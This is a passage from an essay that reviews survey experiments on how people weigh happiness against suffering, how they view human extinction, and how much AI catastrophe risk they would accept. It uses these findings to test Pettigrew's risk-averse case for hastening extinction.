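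### How much happiness outweighs suffering

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked 474 Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always feel as if they are falling in love while the rest always feel as if they are being tortured. On average, participants said that 76 per cent of the people would have to be happy for it to be better that this world exists than that it doesn't, or about three happy people for each unhappy one.

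Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so in a second experiment, with 356 people, the researchers described a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss). They varied whether the happiness and suffering were extreme or mild. The last column below shows what simple addition would require, assuming "mild" means 10 on that scale.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share of happy people required, on average | Share required by addition |
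|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | just over 50% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | just over 50% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 9% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 91% |

People's answers depended on the intensity of happiness and suffering, but far less than they would if people added the two up. They wanted a clear majority of blissful people to make up for mild unhappiness in the rest. Yet they would also accept a world in which 18 per cent suffer the worst pain imaginable while everyone else is mildly content, which is hard to reconcile with giving suffering extra weight.

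The third experiment best separates risk aversion from a judgement about suffering. The researchers told 278 people that the happiness and suffering were mild and exactly equal in intensity, and excluded the few who rejected this. The average answer fell to 62 per cent happy people, or about 1.6 for each unhappy one. The most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of people answered 50 or 51.

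This question involves no uncertainty, so an outside observer's risk aversion can't explain the average answer. Many people seem to think suffering matters somewhat more than equal happiness. But some may have imagined waking up as a random inhabitant, which would make the question a gamble again.

Whether the extra weight is 1.6 or 3 can change a decision. In the earlier gamble with a 25 per cent chance of lasting misery, a risk-neutral person prefers certain extinction if misery counts more than 2.2 times as much as happiness. She would choose extinction using the first experiment's average and take the gamble using the third's. The weight matters less in Pettigrew's model, because he assumes lasting happiness is a hundred times as likely as lasting misery. Tripling the badness of misery lowers the k at which hastening extinction becomes the better choice only from 1.41 to 1.31, and a risk-neutral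 donor would still prevent extinction.

The question's wording may also have produced part of the effect. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, Bruers thought the researchers were too quick to conclude that people give suffering more weight than happiness, and suggested reversing the question. Someone who says 60 per cent of people must be happy for a world to be good on balance might also say 60 per cent must be unhappy for it to be bad. That person would want a clear margin in either direction, without giving suffering extra weight.

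Two further experiments support his doubt. In one, 157 people considered adding one person to a world of a million people with neutral lives. They thought adding a very happy person was about as good as adding a very unhappy one was bad. In the other, 369 people made the same judgment about adding someone to an empty world or to a world of ten billion. Most people thought that creating a happy person improves the world, which also counts against the person-affecting view in Bostrom's model.

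The asymmetry between happiness and misery reappears when people compare populations of different sizes. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to choose between two civilisations that would last for millions of years, one ten times larger than the other. If everyone was happy, people preferred 10,000 inhabitants to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. If everyone was miserable, they always preferred the smaller civilisation, and more strongly as the numbers grew.

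This is the troubling combination that *Beyond Existential Risk* describes, in which the value of happiness levels off while the badness of misery does not. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* treats the results as support for concentrating on preventing the worst futures, but the support is weak. Several people worried about overcrowding, although the instructions had ruled it out. The median respondent gave 100 as the ideal size of a miserable civilisation, when the obvious answer is zero.

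### Would most people refuse to end the world?

None of these experiments asked anyone to choose between extinction and a risk of lasting misery. No survey that asks this has turned up, though one may exist. The critic's prediction is therefore still a guess, with only indirect evidence to support it.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues surveyed two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, and 143 people in China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026). In each sample, 66 to 70 per cent said that extinction in the next hundred years would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. On average, people thought extinction would be bad even without suffering, and worse if it were painful. Most people would therefore probably dislike the Quiet End Foundation's aim, though a sizeable minority might not.

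Their reasons fit Pettigrew's suggestion that ordinary people care about more than pleasure and pain. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Pettigrew's utilities leave out the first two, so people who reject his conclusion for those reasons can still accept Buchak's rule.

People's opposition to extinction might weaken if they thought about lasting misery. Schubert and colleagues found that descriptions of a good future made extinction seem worse, so a vivid description of a terrible future might make extinction seem better. Their main experiments did not include a miserable future, so the results don't show whether a one in ten million chance of misery would affect people at all, or would horrify them so much that they ignored how unlikely it was.

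A better test would avoid such tiny chances. Researchers could ask people to choose between certain, painless extinction and the gamble with a 25 per cent chance of lasting misery, then change the probabilities until people switched their choice. If researchers also asked the earlier question about a universe with both happy and miserable regions, they could see how much of people's caution came from their view of suffering.

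Even a clear result wouldn't settle the moral question. In the online discussion of *The psychology of population ethics*, a reader asked whether philosophers should move towards the public's views, and noted that those views look inconsistent. People weigh suffering more heavily than happiness, yet they also think it can be good to add unhappy lives if doing so raises average happiness. Caviola and colleagues found that encouraging people to reflect strengthened their preference for the better total, so first reactions are a particularly poor guide. Still, anyone who defends Buchak's rule because it fits ordinary choices can't dismiss ordinary reactions when they are inconvenient.

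### How much risk from AI people would accept

Most people may well be risk-averse about money, but their everyday bets are weak evidence of how they would weigh a one in 100,000 chance of a wonderful future. The questions in surveys about AI are closer to that choice.

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a survey of 933 Australians. Half would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a majority supported even 50-year delays. The researchers compiled their technical report in November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026).

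Risk aversion is a poor explanation of these people's answers, even though they sound extremely risk-averse. Suppose someone has 40 years left, cares only about her own lifespan, and takes "catastrophe" to mean that everyone dies. If she were risk-neutral, she would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 33 per cent for an extra 20 years. To refuse a 1 per cent risk under Buchak's rule, she would need k above 40, far beyond Buchak's limit of about 2.6. Alternatively, she might refuse because the extra 20 years would add only about 1 per cent to the value of the 40 she already has.

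Concern for the future would explain the refusal much more easily. A risk-neutral person should refuse if losing humanity's future matters as much as losing another 1,940 years of life for every person now alive. That is less than a 600,000th of Pettigrew's long happy future, so a person who gave that future any serious weight would refuse without being risk-averse. But most people in Schubert's experiments did not seem to think about the long future until someone reminded them of it.

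Distrust is another possibility. Only 23 per cent of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure AI is safe. Someone who doubts the companies may not believe that the risk is really 1 per cent, or that people will live longer. People may also object to anyone imposing such a risk on the public, whatever the odds.

The answers are very different from the advice in Bostrom's model. In its simplest version, the ten-year delay would cut average remaining life from about 1,330 years to 1,090, because more than a fifth of people would die while waiting. The Australian question offered only 20 extra years, so it doesn't confirm Haggstrom's view that an average person would refuse a 1 per cent risk for a far longer life. But if half the public rejects a 1 per cent risk even when climate change is also solved, developers can't assume they have the solid majority Haggstrom thinks they need.

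People's answers in the same survey depended heavily on the question. Ninety-four per cent demanded that AI be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. If the half who did not refuse the 1 per cent risk would accept it, then at least 44 per cent of people both demanded aviation-level safety and accepted a risk 300,000 times as high as that of a flight. These answers may be consistent, since only one question offered a benefit in return, but neither alone gives a government a usable limit on risk.

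Noetel compares the public's demands with experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which run from 2 to 25 per cent. The comparison shows how far expected safety falls short of what people want, but not whether AI researchers are less cautious than the public, because the risk a researcher expects may differ from the risk she would accept.

People seem much less cautious when asked about preventing extinction than when asked about accepting a new risk. Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China, while the median estimates of the actual risk were 5 and 15 per cent. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes and thinks extinction is by far the worst ought to act at much lower probabilities, provided something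 useful can be done.

In one American sample, 63 per cent agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority. When another sample had to rank it against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Difference-making risk aversion could explain the ranking, since spending on those five problems is fairly sure to help someone. Greater concern for people suffering now could also explain it. Coleman and colleagues did not test models of risk aversion, but they suggest that future research do so.

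Two experiments tested whether people's priorities could be changed. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, some people first considered a risk to a city of a million. This lowered the median probability at which extinction would become the top priority from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but it did not change how people ranked extinction against other issues. In the second, some of the 568 participants took a short course in expected value. The course had no effect on priorities, though those who took it thought extinction less likely, with a median estimate of 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent among those who did not.

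Even the untrained groups differed between the two experiments, which were only two months apart. On a scale from −3 to +3, the first group leaned slightly towards preventing extinction (+0.54), while the second leaned towards the other issues (−0.68). One possible reason is that the first group had just read about a risk that would kill the entire world's population.

Voters show a similar gap between belief and priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent listed AI among their two most important issues. Some of the 27 per cent may think nothing can be done, and others may have used "likely" to express unease. A commenter on *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, a post about an earlier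 survey, doubted that most people can judge probabilities between 0.001 and 10 per cent well. The probability of lasting misery that Pettigrew uses is a hundredth of the lowest figure in that range.

So "most people are risk-averse" may be true of ordinary bets but the wrong premise for Pettigrew's argument. The public's refusal to accept AI risk is too strong for any reasonable risk function to explain, and the low priority people give to preventing extinction is evidence in the opposite direction. Neither result gives a k between 1 and 2.6, which his calculation needs.

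### Choosing for other people

Pettigrew also needs a reason to give cautious people extra influence when a choice affects others. His case would be stronger if people took fewer risks for others than for themselves, as he thinks the mountain guide should. The Australian survey can't test whether they do, because a catastrophe would harm the respondents along with everyone else.

In Caviola and colleagues' experiments on suffering, some participants judged a world where some people were happy and others unhappy, while other participants judged a world where each person was happy part of the time. Both groups required almost the same share of happiness: 76 and 75 per cent when the feelings were extreme, and 62 and 60 per cent when they were mild. So participants were hardly more protective when suffering and happiness fell on different people. The comparison is indirect, though, because they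 were judging finished worlds, without taking any risk or causing any harm.

Having to cause the harm seems to matter more. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study by Rozin and Royzman, in which 14 people imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. All 14 refused to press it, and 13 said that no number of people receiving the pleasure would be enough. The sample is far too small to show what the public thinks. But risk aversion can't explain these refusals, because the button's effects were certain. A rule against harming people without their consent can explain them, as Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest it does in the case of the mountain guide.

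Experiments with real gambles could test whether people are also more cautious for others than for themselves when nobody could be harmed. If they are, that would lend some support to the intuitions behind Buchak's Risk Principle, but it would not show whose attitude to risk should guide a choice about extinction.
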